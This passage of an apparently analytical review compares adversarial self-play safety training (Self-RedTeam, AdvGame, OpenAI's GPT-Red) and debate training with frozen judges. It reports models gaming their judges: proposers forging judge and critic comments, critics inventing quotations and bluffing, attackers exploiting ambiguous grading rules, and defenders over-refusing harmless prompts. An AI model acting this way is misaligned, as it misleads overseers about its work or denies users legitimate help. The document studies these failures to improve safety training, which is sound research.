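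The rest of that system's design doesn't discourage refusal either. Its 5,000 training goals are all harmful, and a proactive refusal gets the best possible safety score. After training, its models refused 24% to 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, compared with 28% to 36% for four other defences. The comparison leaves out undefended models, so we can't tell how many of these refusals the training added.

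AdvGame, the system in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, drops the zero-sum rewards and the shared network. Its designers argue that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too easy. If an attack makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender loses and the attacker wins, because gibberish is neither helpful nor a good way to handle a harmful request. Confusing a model this way reveals little about whether it will do something harmful.

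AdvGame instead swaps the two players' goals depending on whether the seed is harmful. The defender earns its reward by deflecting on harmful seeds and complying on harmless ones, and the attacker earns its reward by getting the defender to do the opposite. Gibberish is a poor result for both. AdvGame also discourages flat refusal, because a good deflection has to engage with the question and offer safe, related information. In a sample of the judge's instructions, refusals score 3 to 5 out of 10 and good deflections score 8 to 10.

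However, the gibberish objection depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's classifiers check for harm and refusal, not whether the text makes sense. If they labelled gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the defender would get full marks for answering a harmless prompt with gibberish, so in that game gibberish would be mainly the defender's exploit.

AdvGame's results don't settle the dispute over payoffs. The table shows attack success rates, the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply, for versions of Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of adversarial prompts.

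| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, trained on scores for single replies | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame without averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with a fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

The full system did much better than Self-RedTeam, but it also used a different judge and training algorithm and learned from comparisons between pairs of replies. The version trained on single scores is the closest match to Self-RedTeam. With swapped payoffs and separate networks, it nearly halved attack success on WildJailbreak but lowered it by only two points on HarmBench.

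AdvGame normally generates its training text with a running average of recent weights instead of the newest ones. Without this averaging, it did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three collections, even with its recommended payoffs. Better payoffs may help, but they weren't enough by themselves. Resolving the dispute would take an ablation that changes only the rewards back to zero-sum, and none has been published.

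### One network or two

Sharing a network creates a different problem. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* trains its network to maximise λ times the attacker's reward plus the defender's reward, where λ sets the attacker's weight. Because the two rewards add up to 1, this total equals

λ + (1 − λ) × defender's reward.

At λ = 1, the total is always 1, so no change to the network can raise it. Training can progress only if the algorithm credits each role's text with that role's own reward. Liu and colleagues similarly found in practice that normalising the two roles' training signals separately was critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards.

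*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that sharing weights also ties the attacker and defender roles together, so a network that learns to be safe may stop writing attacks. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, another open-weight model, refused to write them, so the researchers used a version with its safeguards removed as the attacker. They also argue that a model that can generate harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

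An ablation in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* favours using one model as both attacker and defender. Without the shared model, attack success against Qwen2.5 7B rose from 1.3–3.0% to 4.9–7.1%, depending on the attack. An attacker that shares the defender's weights may be better at finding its weaknesses. The ablation doesn't address the objection that the finished model can still write attacks, because it measured only how well the model resisted them.

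### Checks on what the attacker submits

Self-RedTeam gives the attacker a bonus for keeping the seed's intent and an equal penalty for changing it, but the attacker can still gain more than it loses by changing the intent if the reward for winning is large enough. The check also covers only whether a prompt is harmful or harmless, not its topic. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender kept writing prompts about disinformation campaigns, even when its seeds were about other things. A check for harmfulness alone would pass such a prompt for any harmful seed.

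The mix of prompts provides a second safeguard. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds, and the defender receives the other half unchanged. A quarter of the defender's prompts are therefore unaltered harmless requests, whatever the attacker does.

AdvGame's faithfulness check is stricter. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed, and a judge decides whether each preserves the seed's meaning. An unfaithful prompt always ranks below a faithful one, however harmful a reply it might draw. If neither is faithful, the algorithm skips the seed. The defender never trains on unfaithful prompts. It gives two replies to each faithful prompt, and the algorithm scores the attacker against the better one, so one bad reply isn't enough for the attacker to win.

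All this assumes that the faithfulness judge is right. In AdvGame, that judge is the same language model that compares the replies, given different instructions. An attacker could learn which changes of meaning the model tends to miss, just as a defender could learn which poor replies it tends to prefer.

GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI describes in *GPT-Red*, mostly plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. It could cheat by changing things that a real attacker couldn't reach, so OpenAI lets it alter only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, sometimes with a required format or maximum length. Programs and language models check whether each attack is valid, and an invalid one earns zero. If a valid attack that fails also earns zero, the scoring doesn't penalize cheating any more than failure. AdvGame's scoring does, because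 it ranks a faithful prompt that fails above an unfaithful one.

GPT-Red also trains on requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. A judge grades how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, and two filters limit reward hacking. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to transform it, since the reply would give the user nothing materially new. The other rejects prompts that don't look like plausible user conversations.

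When GPT-Red plants instructions, the attacker typically earns a reward if the defending agent carries out the planted goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and also completes the original task. An agent that stopped working whenever it read something suspicious would earn nothing, and neither would its attacker. Requiring task completion deals with blanket refusal more directly than adding harmless prompts does, but the referee must be able to check that the task was completed.

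Attackers still found scoring errors in tasks where a program, rather than a judge model, checks whether the defender has broken a rule. Some learned to write requests that exploited an ambiguity in the rule or the reward function, so that the program could count a sensible reply as a violation. *GPT-Red* describes such prompts as common tricks. They are the red-teaming equivalent of a critic getting a right answer rejected. The payoff model predicts that this tactic will become more attractive as the defender improves.

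OpenAI also used a set of these prompts as a robustness benchmark. A better score on it may come partly from the defender learning how the program applies an ambiguous rule.

Storing old attacks could have a similar effect. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* keeps prompts that beat the defender and replays them, favouring those with low rewards and those it has seldom replayed. It removes a prompt once the defender scores well on it. Without replay, attack success against Qwen2.5 7B rose to between 4.3% and 5.8%, so replay seems to help. But a prompt that the judge consistently misgraded would stay in the store and keep being replayed, which would push the defender towards whatever reply the judge scored well.

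### Training against a fixed opponent

AdvGame's fixed attacker learned to produce prompts in the right format but not to make them more effective. The defender trained against it was less robust on all three collections than the one trained against the learning attacker, but had about the same general ability. Training against the learning attacker halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, but training against the fixed one had already achieved between 82% and 99% of the total reduction in failures.

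Liu and colleagues found a larger difference with Qwen2.5 14B. Training on a fixed set of prompts cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 74% to 51%, while self-play cut it to 27%. The defender trained on fixed prompts quickly became almost perfectly harmless on them, so its reward gave little sign that it would do worse on other prompts.

In smaller experiments, OpenAI trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test prompts on the defender, and an attacker that kept learning. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, so letting a frozen attacker test prompts didn't fully make up for its lack of further training.

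Freezing the defender has a different effect. It narrows the attacker's range of tactics, much like mode collapse in a GAN. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. This narrowing doesn't require a faulty judge, because the fixed defender may have one weakness that the attacker can keep exploiting.

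A learning defender doesn't always prevent this. OpenAI's preliminary self-play runs with a single defender often produced attackers that used only a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders, each robust to different attacks, gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weakness. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others. *GPT-Red* and Liu and colleagues differ on whether one learning defender is enough, possibly because their tasks and training scales were so different.

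OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the production model GPT-5.6, training on the weaker half and keeping the stronger half for testing. On held-out attacks, datasets and types of task, the model resisted more than 50% of attacks, and up to 89%. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in an internal copy of a public red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from that competition, after the researchers corrected one misgraded result.

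### Over-refusal

A defender could get good results like these by learning the quirks of the judge that trained it. Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that this did not happen in their system. Training with a different classifier improved eight of eleven safety measures. Automated attacks scored by other judges succeeded less often, with one method's success rate against Qwen2.5 7B falling from 30.5% to 18.5% and another's from 88% to 80%. The defender improved on benchmarks that have their own labels. This is good evidence that the defender did not rely on quirks specific to one judge, but it does not rule out gains from refusing more often, because almost any judge of harmfulness would score a refusal as safe.

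The best check is to measure how often the defender answers harmless prompts that look like attacks. WildJailbreak contains both these prompts and real attacks, and the table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The upper five rows come from Liu and colleagues' tests and the rest from AdvGame's, which used a different judge, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, % | Harmless prompts answered, % |
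|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5 | 98.4 |
| Fixed prompts, no attacker | 34.5 | 95.2 |
| Self-play with added ordinary examples | 21.4 | 93.6 |
| Self-play | 14.0 | 85.2 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 2.4 | 52.8 |
| Original model, retested | 58.6 | 98.8 |
| Self-RedTeam, retrained | 11.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvGame | 6.4 | 69.9 |
| AdvGame, trained on scores for single replies | 1.5 | 45.6 |

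Within each set, whenever attack success fell, the share of harmless prompts answered fell too. The safest-looking versions refused or evaded about half of those prompts. With LifelongSA, an earlier method that also trains an attacker and a defender, the closely related Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 0.1% but answered only 11.2% of the harmless prompts. The trade-off isn't completely fixed, since a variant of AdvGame with a different loss had an attack success rate of 6.3% and answered 78.8%.

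Liu and colleagues credit the players' hidden reasoning with preventing most of the over-refusal. The reasoning raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 52.8% to 85.2%. Adding ordinary examples raised it further to 93.6%, but also let more attacks succeed.

Qwen2.5 7B fared much better than Llama under AdvGame, answering 94.4% of the harmless prompts after training, down from 100%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* attributes the difference to the attackers. Llama's attacker was probably too weak to write many harmless prompts that tricked the defender into deflecting, so the defender had little chance to learn from these mistakes. This fits the explanation based on relative ability but remains untested. An obvious test, which the researchers left out, would be to add ready-made harmless prompts of this kind to the training data.

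Some tests do not detect the problem. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The Llama version without hidden reasoning answered 98.5% of these harmless questions, up from 92.4% before training, but it failed to answer nearly half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. AdvGame's Llama defender also improved on XSTest while getting worse on WildJailbreak. A defender can evidently learn that a single alarming word is harmless and still reject harmless prompts structured like attacks.

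*GPT-Red* lists over-refusal among the things OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 but gives no figure. The requirement to finish the original task should have limited over-refusal during self-play, but without the figure we can't tell how much of the production model's robustness came with extra caution.

### Turn order and trial queries

In all of these games, the defender reads the whole attack before replying. If moving last were decisive, the defender should be the main exploiter. Over-refusal shows that it can exploit the reward, yet most safeguards restrain the attacker, including the intent bonus, the faithfulness ranking, the validity checks and OpenAI's two filters. This is weak evidence that attackers exploit the reward more, since designers also guard against problems they only expect. But the 60% faithfulness rate and the ambiguous prompts show that at least some of these problems were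 real.

The attacker writes the question, whereas a debate proposer has to answer one that someone else chose. The attacker can therefore change the task before the defender acts, which the faithfulness and validity checks are meant to prevent.

Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can also try versions of it on the defender and read the replies. Training discards these trial queries and scores only the final attack, to which the defender gives a fresh reply. The attacker still moves first in the scored game, but it already has some idea of how the defender will respond.

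Trial queries come close to giving the attacker the last move only when the defender's weaknesses are stable. Suppose that 5% of the attacker's prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker that tests 20 independent prompts has a 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64% chance of finding one that works, and that prompt will work again in the final attack. But if every prompt works 5% of the time by luck, a successful trial doesn't help the attacker choose a prompt, and the final attack still has a 5% chance of working.

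OpenAI compared an attacker that could revise its prompts after each reply with one that made the same number of independent attempts. Revising worked better, especially with many queries, so the attacker benefited from the information in the replies as well as from the number of tries. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it had no access to the defender and substantially better when it did. Similarly, in Go, an adversary won far more often when it could simulate KataGo's search exactly.

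These experiments measured successful attacks, not exploitation of the judge. The two could be linked, because GPT-Red's trial tool can return judge models' feedback along with the defender's reply. An attacker could use that feedback to find the judge's errors as well as the defender's weaknesses, while the defender gets no trial replies.

Trial queries aren't necessary for exploitation, however. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender without trial queries, and it still abandoned the intent of about 40% of its seeds. Its training rewards gave it similar information more slowly, and that information stayed current because the defender didn't change.

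## Debate training runs with a frozen judge

A debate proposer answers a question that someone else has set, so it can't change the task as a red-teaming attacker can. But both the proposer and the critic can still mislead the judge. Two training experiments from 2026 used mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could see which player was misleading the judge. In one, the proposer exploited the judge until the researchers added a critic, while in the other, the critic came to exploit the judge.

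### A proposer alone with the judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which got about 67% of the held-out problems right when solving them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one, which is the situation debate is meant for.

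The experiment compared the two-turn debate described earlier with a one-turn game that has no critic and a three-turn game in which the proposer answers the critique. The proposer earns r, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic earns 1 − r. A rebuttal earns the same r as the solution it defends. In a fourth set-up, an answer checker replaced the judge to show roughly how well the model could do with accurate rewards.

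The algorithm picks a turn at random, plays the game once up to that point, then generates several versions of the chosen turn and plays each through to a verdict. It trains only on the chosen turn, so in a two-turn game, about half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge by writing comments in the name of the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, used shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

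One transcript concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 to it in order. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it after some of the others, and including those cases brings the total to 704. The proposer then wrote a series of imaginary reviews in which the critic found no flaw and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

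Although the judge's weights never changed, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. Error rates measured before training would have poorly predicted how this judge behaved later.

Skill at persuading the judge also seems to have carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on the true answers, it scored much better on its training problems than on held-out ones. The gap was far smaller when the judge supplied the reward. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap a lot with the true answers but only a little with the judge's reward. The researchers suggest that a trick that works on the judge tends to work on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. This is relevant to how hard each is to learn, which the payoff model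 leaves out.

Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and sped up exploitation, although the format should have made the judge's job easier. Pairwise judging did no better in a trial.

### Adding a critic with a word limit

The critic changed the outcome, provided that its critiques were short.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Runs | Peak held-out accuracy | After the peak |
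|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge, with a critic limited to 50–150 words | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stays level |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy stays roughly level |

The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge's reward and the true reward, or about 45%. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run's score were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be about 65%. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

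Accuracy staying level after the peak matters more than the two extra points. Someone training on a task without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that can safely run past that point is very useful. The judge's MCC also took much longer to decline with a critic than without one.

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and trained the proposer on only half of each batch, so the proposer may have had less time to find the judge's weaknesses. That could explain part of this stability. I doubt it explains all of it, because the proposer seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through and the judge remained reliable afterwards. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would settle the question.

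In the transcripts, the proposer also stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, which convinced the judge, and it quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

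The critics learned the same adversarial habits despite having different instructions. One was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and the other to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Training rewarded them only for rejections, and this overrode the instruction to be fair, which is good evidence that rewards shape what a critic learns.

A critic can also cause a false rejection using only true statements. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solution that skips a step can still reach the right answer. After a fair criticism of the reasoning, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to rule correctly, and a weak judge can't be relied on to do that. The critic can also point out that a solution cites an advanced result without proof. The judge's instructions require it to fail any such solution, but the ground truth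 depends only on the final answer.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to under fifty words. It could no longer solve most problems on its own. In the two-turn game, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations and false claims that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold or capitals. These easily swayed the judge, so a word limit evidently doesn't protect a judge that can't check short false claims. The weakened judge's MCC was also much less stable than the standard judge's.

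The weakened judge's MCC held up best in the three-turn game, which includes a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with a rebuttal it came close to its level in the two-turn game under the standard judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at a similar rate, so the researchers suggested that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, which was already holding up, adding a rebuttal brought no benefit.

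The proposer's rebuttals fell short of honest argument. The proposer used bold type and capitals, as the critic had, and accused the critic of misrepresenting it. The judge still focused more on mathematical details than in the two-turn game. The higher MCC suggests that these rebuttals helped right answers more than wrong ones, as the payoff model requires.

### Critics that don't learn, and critics trained on the truth

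Training the critic seems to matter. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs with no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two players must learn together. A proposer facing a frozen critic can learn which errors the critic misses, much as BigGAN's generator learned what its frozen discriminator would accept. But the researchers give no figures for these runs, and in Arcadia Alignment's tests without training, optimising the critic added little.

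In another experiment, the researchers investigated why the critic stopped improving so early. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether the solution was right, it learned to do this reasonably well on held-out problems. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or supporting it, it improved only slowly.

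So the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than it can convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from or that the judge is too hard to sway. Either would make honest criticism a slow way to earn reward. In the unlimited runs, long critiques easily swayed the same kind of judge, which may be why the critic wrote them.

### An experiment in which the critic won

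A separate experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, trained debaters built on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen model itself. One version of the game had two turns, and the other had four: a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

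The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, it ended lowest when the proposer trained without a critic, higher with one, and highest when the proposer trained on true answers. With the Qwen judge, the results of the three setups were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start.

The verdicts still got worse. In the four-turn game with the Llama judge, they matched ground truth much less often after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's verdicts changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

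The critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional terms. In the four-turn game, it also learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then denounce it in its final reply, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut in the turn between. Only a player that speaks twice and last can use this trick, so it is unusually direct evidence that turn order affects how a player exploits the judge.

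The researchers named two causes. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, not for being honest, and it speaks last in both versions. They trained each set-up with only one random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the game without a critic, so the accuracy comparison deserves less weight than the transcripts.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
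|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sometimes weakened | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own base model |
| Difficulty | Proposer right on roughly 65–75% of problems | Proposer right on most problems from the start |
| Limit on a critique | 50, 100 or 150 words | 768 tokens, or somewhat over 500 words |
| Last speaker in the longest game | Proposer | Critic |
| Judge during debate training | Fairly stable with the standard judge | Rejected more and more correct solutions |
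| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then stayed level | Rose throughout |

The payoff explanation fits the difference in difficulty. The Qwen proposer was right more often, so its critic had less to gain from finding real mistakes. But it also had a looser word limit and spoke last, so the comparison can't show how much difficulty mattered.

Learning speed is a weaker explanation. In the DeepMind experiment, one network played both roles, so the critic's dominance in the early runs can't have come from a larger network or a higher learning rate. The critic could still have dominated because its role was easier, since the same stock complaint can be used against thousands of different solutions.

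### Why accuracy rose in one experiment and collapsed in the other

The critic exploited the judge both in the Qwen experiment and in DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit. The proposer kept getting better at mathematics in the Qwen experiment, but Kenton and colleagues report that its accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs.

The most likely reason is how much information the verdicts still contained. In the payoff model, a proposer still gains from accuracy under a harsh critic as long as A, the acceptance rate for right answers, stays above F, the rate for wrong ones. But if the critic drives both rates to nearly zero, nearly every solution earns the same reward, and training has little basis for favoring one over another. DeepMind's unrestricted critic came close to this case by winning on almost all problems.

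The Qwen critic's limit of 768 tokens was several times looser than DeepMind's, but it may still have been tight enough to stop the critic from always winning. An easy way to check would be to rerun the DeepMind experiment with limits of, say, 300 and 600 words and record A and F separately.

The Qwen proposer may also have needed less help. Its accuracy rose even with the weak judge and no critic, the set-up in which DeepMind's proposer eventually went wrong. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered the problems before training, and they think this is why its researchers made the task harder by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain could then have come from learning to fit a solution within that limit, which the model might learn even from a poor reward. The Qwen runs may also have been too short for a collapse, since the researchers budgeted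 for only about 100 steps in each.

The shared network is another possible explanation. The DeepMind team updated all the weights, so the critic's half of the batch still changes the weights the proposer uses when the proposer's reward carries no information. Training a model to write ever longer denunciations could damage its mathematics. Separate networks would prevent this but would need twice the memory. It is hard to choose among these explanations because the DeepMind team describes its unlimited runs only in words, without accuracy curves or error rates.

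### Giving the last word to the proposer or the critic

Both experiments tried a longer debate, with opposite results. In DeepMind's experiment, a third turn gave the proposer the last word, and the weakened judge became more reliable. In the Qwen experiment, third and fourth turns gave the last word back to the critic, and the judge became less reliable over training. Taken at face value, this supports the turn-order explanation.

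The two games differed in too many other ways for this to be conclusive. DeepMind limited critiques and rebuttals to at most 150 words each. It told its judge to ignore who spoke last and warned it that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. The problems were harder for the proposer, so the critic had more real errors to find. The judges were different models with different weaknesses.

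DeepMind's three-turn game also contains more argument than its two-turn game, so the improvement could come from the extra turn. The comparison lacks a four-turn game with the same weakened judge and word limits. If adding a final reply from the critic removed the benefit of the rebuttal, the order of speaking would be the obvious cause.

Tests without training are limited evidence about what happens during training. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes such tests, in which removing the rebuttals barely changed the verdicts, but its conclusion explicitly leaves open whether rebuttals matter in training. They might, because some of the critic's bluffs are less likely to work when the proposer can answer, and a critic needs many games to learn that.

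### Whether a dishonest critic matters

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty matters little, because after training they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. If constant attack teaches the proposer to write correct solutions that withstand it, the critic has served its purpose, even if some of the attacks were lies.

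Some evidence supports this. In one experiment with the weakened judge, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. The proposer soon learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of a normal debate. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. This fits the rewards. Giving wrong answers lowers the proposer's reward, but discrediting correct solutions raises the critic's, so training overrides only the proposer's instructions. The rising accuracy in the Qwen experiment is also consistent with this.

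The collapse in the unlimited runs shows that a lying critic is harmless only while the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Nobody can measure whether this holds on the open-ended tasks for which debate is intended. If the critic wins too easily, the proposer also gets no signal about how to improve.

Kenton and colleagues had hoped for an aggressive search for real flaws, but the results included many silly attempts to impress the judge with capital letters and talk of catastrophic errors. They accept that this does not inspire confidence. Still, they see some merit in a game that is hard on the proposer, since the proposer must produce an overwhelmingly convincing solution. But a correct solution that is difficult to explain would also do badly, and training could steer the model away from work that a weak judge finds hard to follow.

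A more serious objection is that the developers discard the critic's text but deploy the same network that produced it. Kenton and colleagues argue for debate partly because a model rewarded for cheating in training may become more willing to cheat in general. If so, rewarding the network for fabricating quotations when it plays the critic could have a similar effect. The experiments measured the proposer's accuracy and the judge's reliability, which wouldn't reveal such a change. Training the critic as a separate network would avoid the problem.

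The argument also doesn't cover every use of debate. The same team suggests that developers might sometimes run the full debate after training to catch bad behaviour in a deployed model. The critic's statements would then be part of the oversight, so a critic that denounces everything would be of little use.

### Limiting the critic

A word limit, though crude, was the only remedy in these experiments that kept a critic from dominating the judge. The researchers state the limit in the critic's prompt and deduct reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applies only to the text that others can read, so the critic can still reason privately at length and report its best point. In one case, the critic used fewer than 100 words to show that the proposer's minimum depended on a value the variables could not take, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

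Runs with word limits of 50, 100 and 150 had similar peak accuracy. At 150, the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them, but they consider the restriction a real drawback. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the critic may have to assert them without explanation, and the judge then can't distinguish the assertion from a bluff. This drawback would probably be greater for a long research report than for a competition problem.

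The paper on the Qwen experiment proposed a more targeted remedy, a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Suppose that the critic earns 1 point for a rejection, that a bluff raises the chance of rejection from 10% to 50%, and that the proposer exposes 40% of bluffs. A bluff then gains the critic 0.4 points on average, so the penalty has to exceed 1 point to make bluffing unprofitable. If the judge also mistakes 20% of honest critiques for spurious ones, an honest critic would lose at least 0.2 points per critique on average, and might do better by staying silent.

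Somebody also has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the same frozen judge does so, the proposer can exploit it in a new way, by persuading it that every objection is baseless. The penalty would then move the advantage from the critic to the proposer. Neither experiment tested such a penalty.

A related idea is to let the critic concede without losing. Kenton and colleagues allowed such draws in some preliminary debates, which did no better than training with no critic. Rewarding the critic for true verdicts would remove its incentive to bluff, but this requires knowing the correct answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. The critic trained this way also learned slowly.

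*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains the critic to help the writer improve its answer. The writer revises its answer after reading the critique, and one version of the critic's reward depends on whether the critique identified a real weakness and the revision fixed it. This gives the critic less reason to attack a good answer, because there is nothing to improve. In a simpler version, a judge decides only whether the revised answer is better than the original, without seeing the critique, so the critique can't sway the judge directly. But the reward still depends on what a judge model considers better. If the writer also earned more for answers that the judge preferred, the writer and critic would no longer be opponents, and both could gain from a revision that merely looked better.

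### Simultaneous statements and assigned sides

The other remedy proposed after the Qwen experiment is to have both players write their final statements at the same time, so neither can adapt to the other's last move. Nobody has tested this in a game between a proposer and a critic, and the closest evidence comes from an older kind of debate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The debaters wrote their opening speeches simultaneously, read each other's, and then wrote their second speeches simultaneously. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned on human verdicts and then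 froze.

The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. The researchers also trained "consultants" for comparison, which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. As the consultants trained, the judge became more likely to accept their answers but no better at telling which were correct. The debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted from the story, while the consultants began to repeat themselves.

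Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. The correlation between their win rates under the two judges was 0.98. For consultants it was only 0.51, so they had evidently learned more about what persuades the training judge in particular.

Neither player has a structural advantage in this game. They move simultaneously, and each argues the correct side half the time, so neither has an incentive like the critic's to attack correct work. The payoff and turn-order explanations therefore both predict no dominant exploiter, which matches the result. However, training consisted of only two rounds of about 7,500 preference pairs each, and heavier training might have uncovered weaknesses in the judge.

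It is also unclear how much the exchange of arguments mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, and 75% of the time when the researchers placed side by side the speeches of two consultants who had not seen each other's case. The judge was as accurate with one-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, as with two-turn debates. Simultaneous statements may therefore do little harm in a game where refutation has little effect. They would do more harm in mathematics, where a specific objection can be decisive, if the critic had to write before reading the solution. Making only the closing statements simultaneous would avoid this problem.

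When sides are assigned, one debater always has to defend a wrong answer. Because neither debater chooses which answer to propose, the training also doesn't directly teach a model to give better answers.

### A critic that gives probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives probabilities instead of objections. This should remove the incentive to condemn everything, provided that the estimator's reward depends on accuracy. Guan and Hou trained separate copies of small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play such a game on reading-comprehension questions. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as the fixed referee and ruled on the simplest claims by majority vote.

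The estimator was trained at every iteration to minimise its squared error against the referee's labels, and the prover was updated once every five iterations. Squared error discourages overconfidence, since an output of 0.9 for a false claim gives a loss of 0.81, but the estimator can always limit its loss to 0.25 by outputting 0.5.

Little changed during training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In the smallest model, the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near one half.

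The abstract by Guan and Hou describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into uninformative play. The training curves support uninformative play much better than exploitation. The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything, and the researchers note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but the limited scale is at least as plausible a cause. The debates were shallow, the labels were noisy, and training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days.

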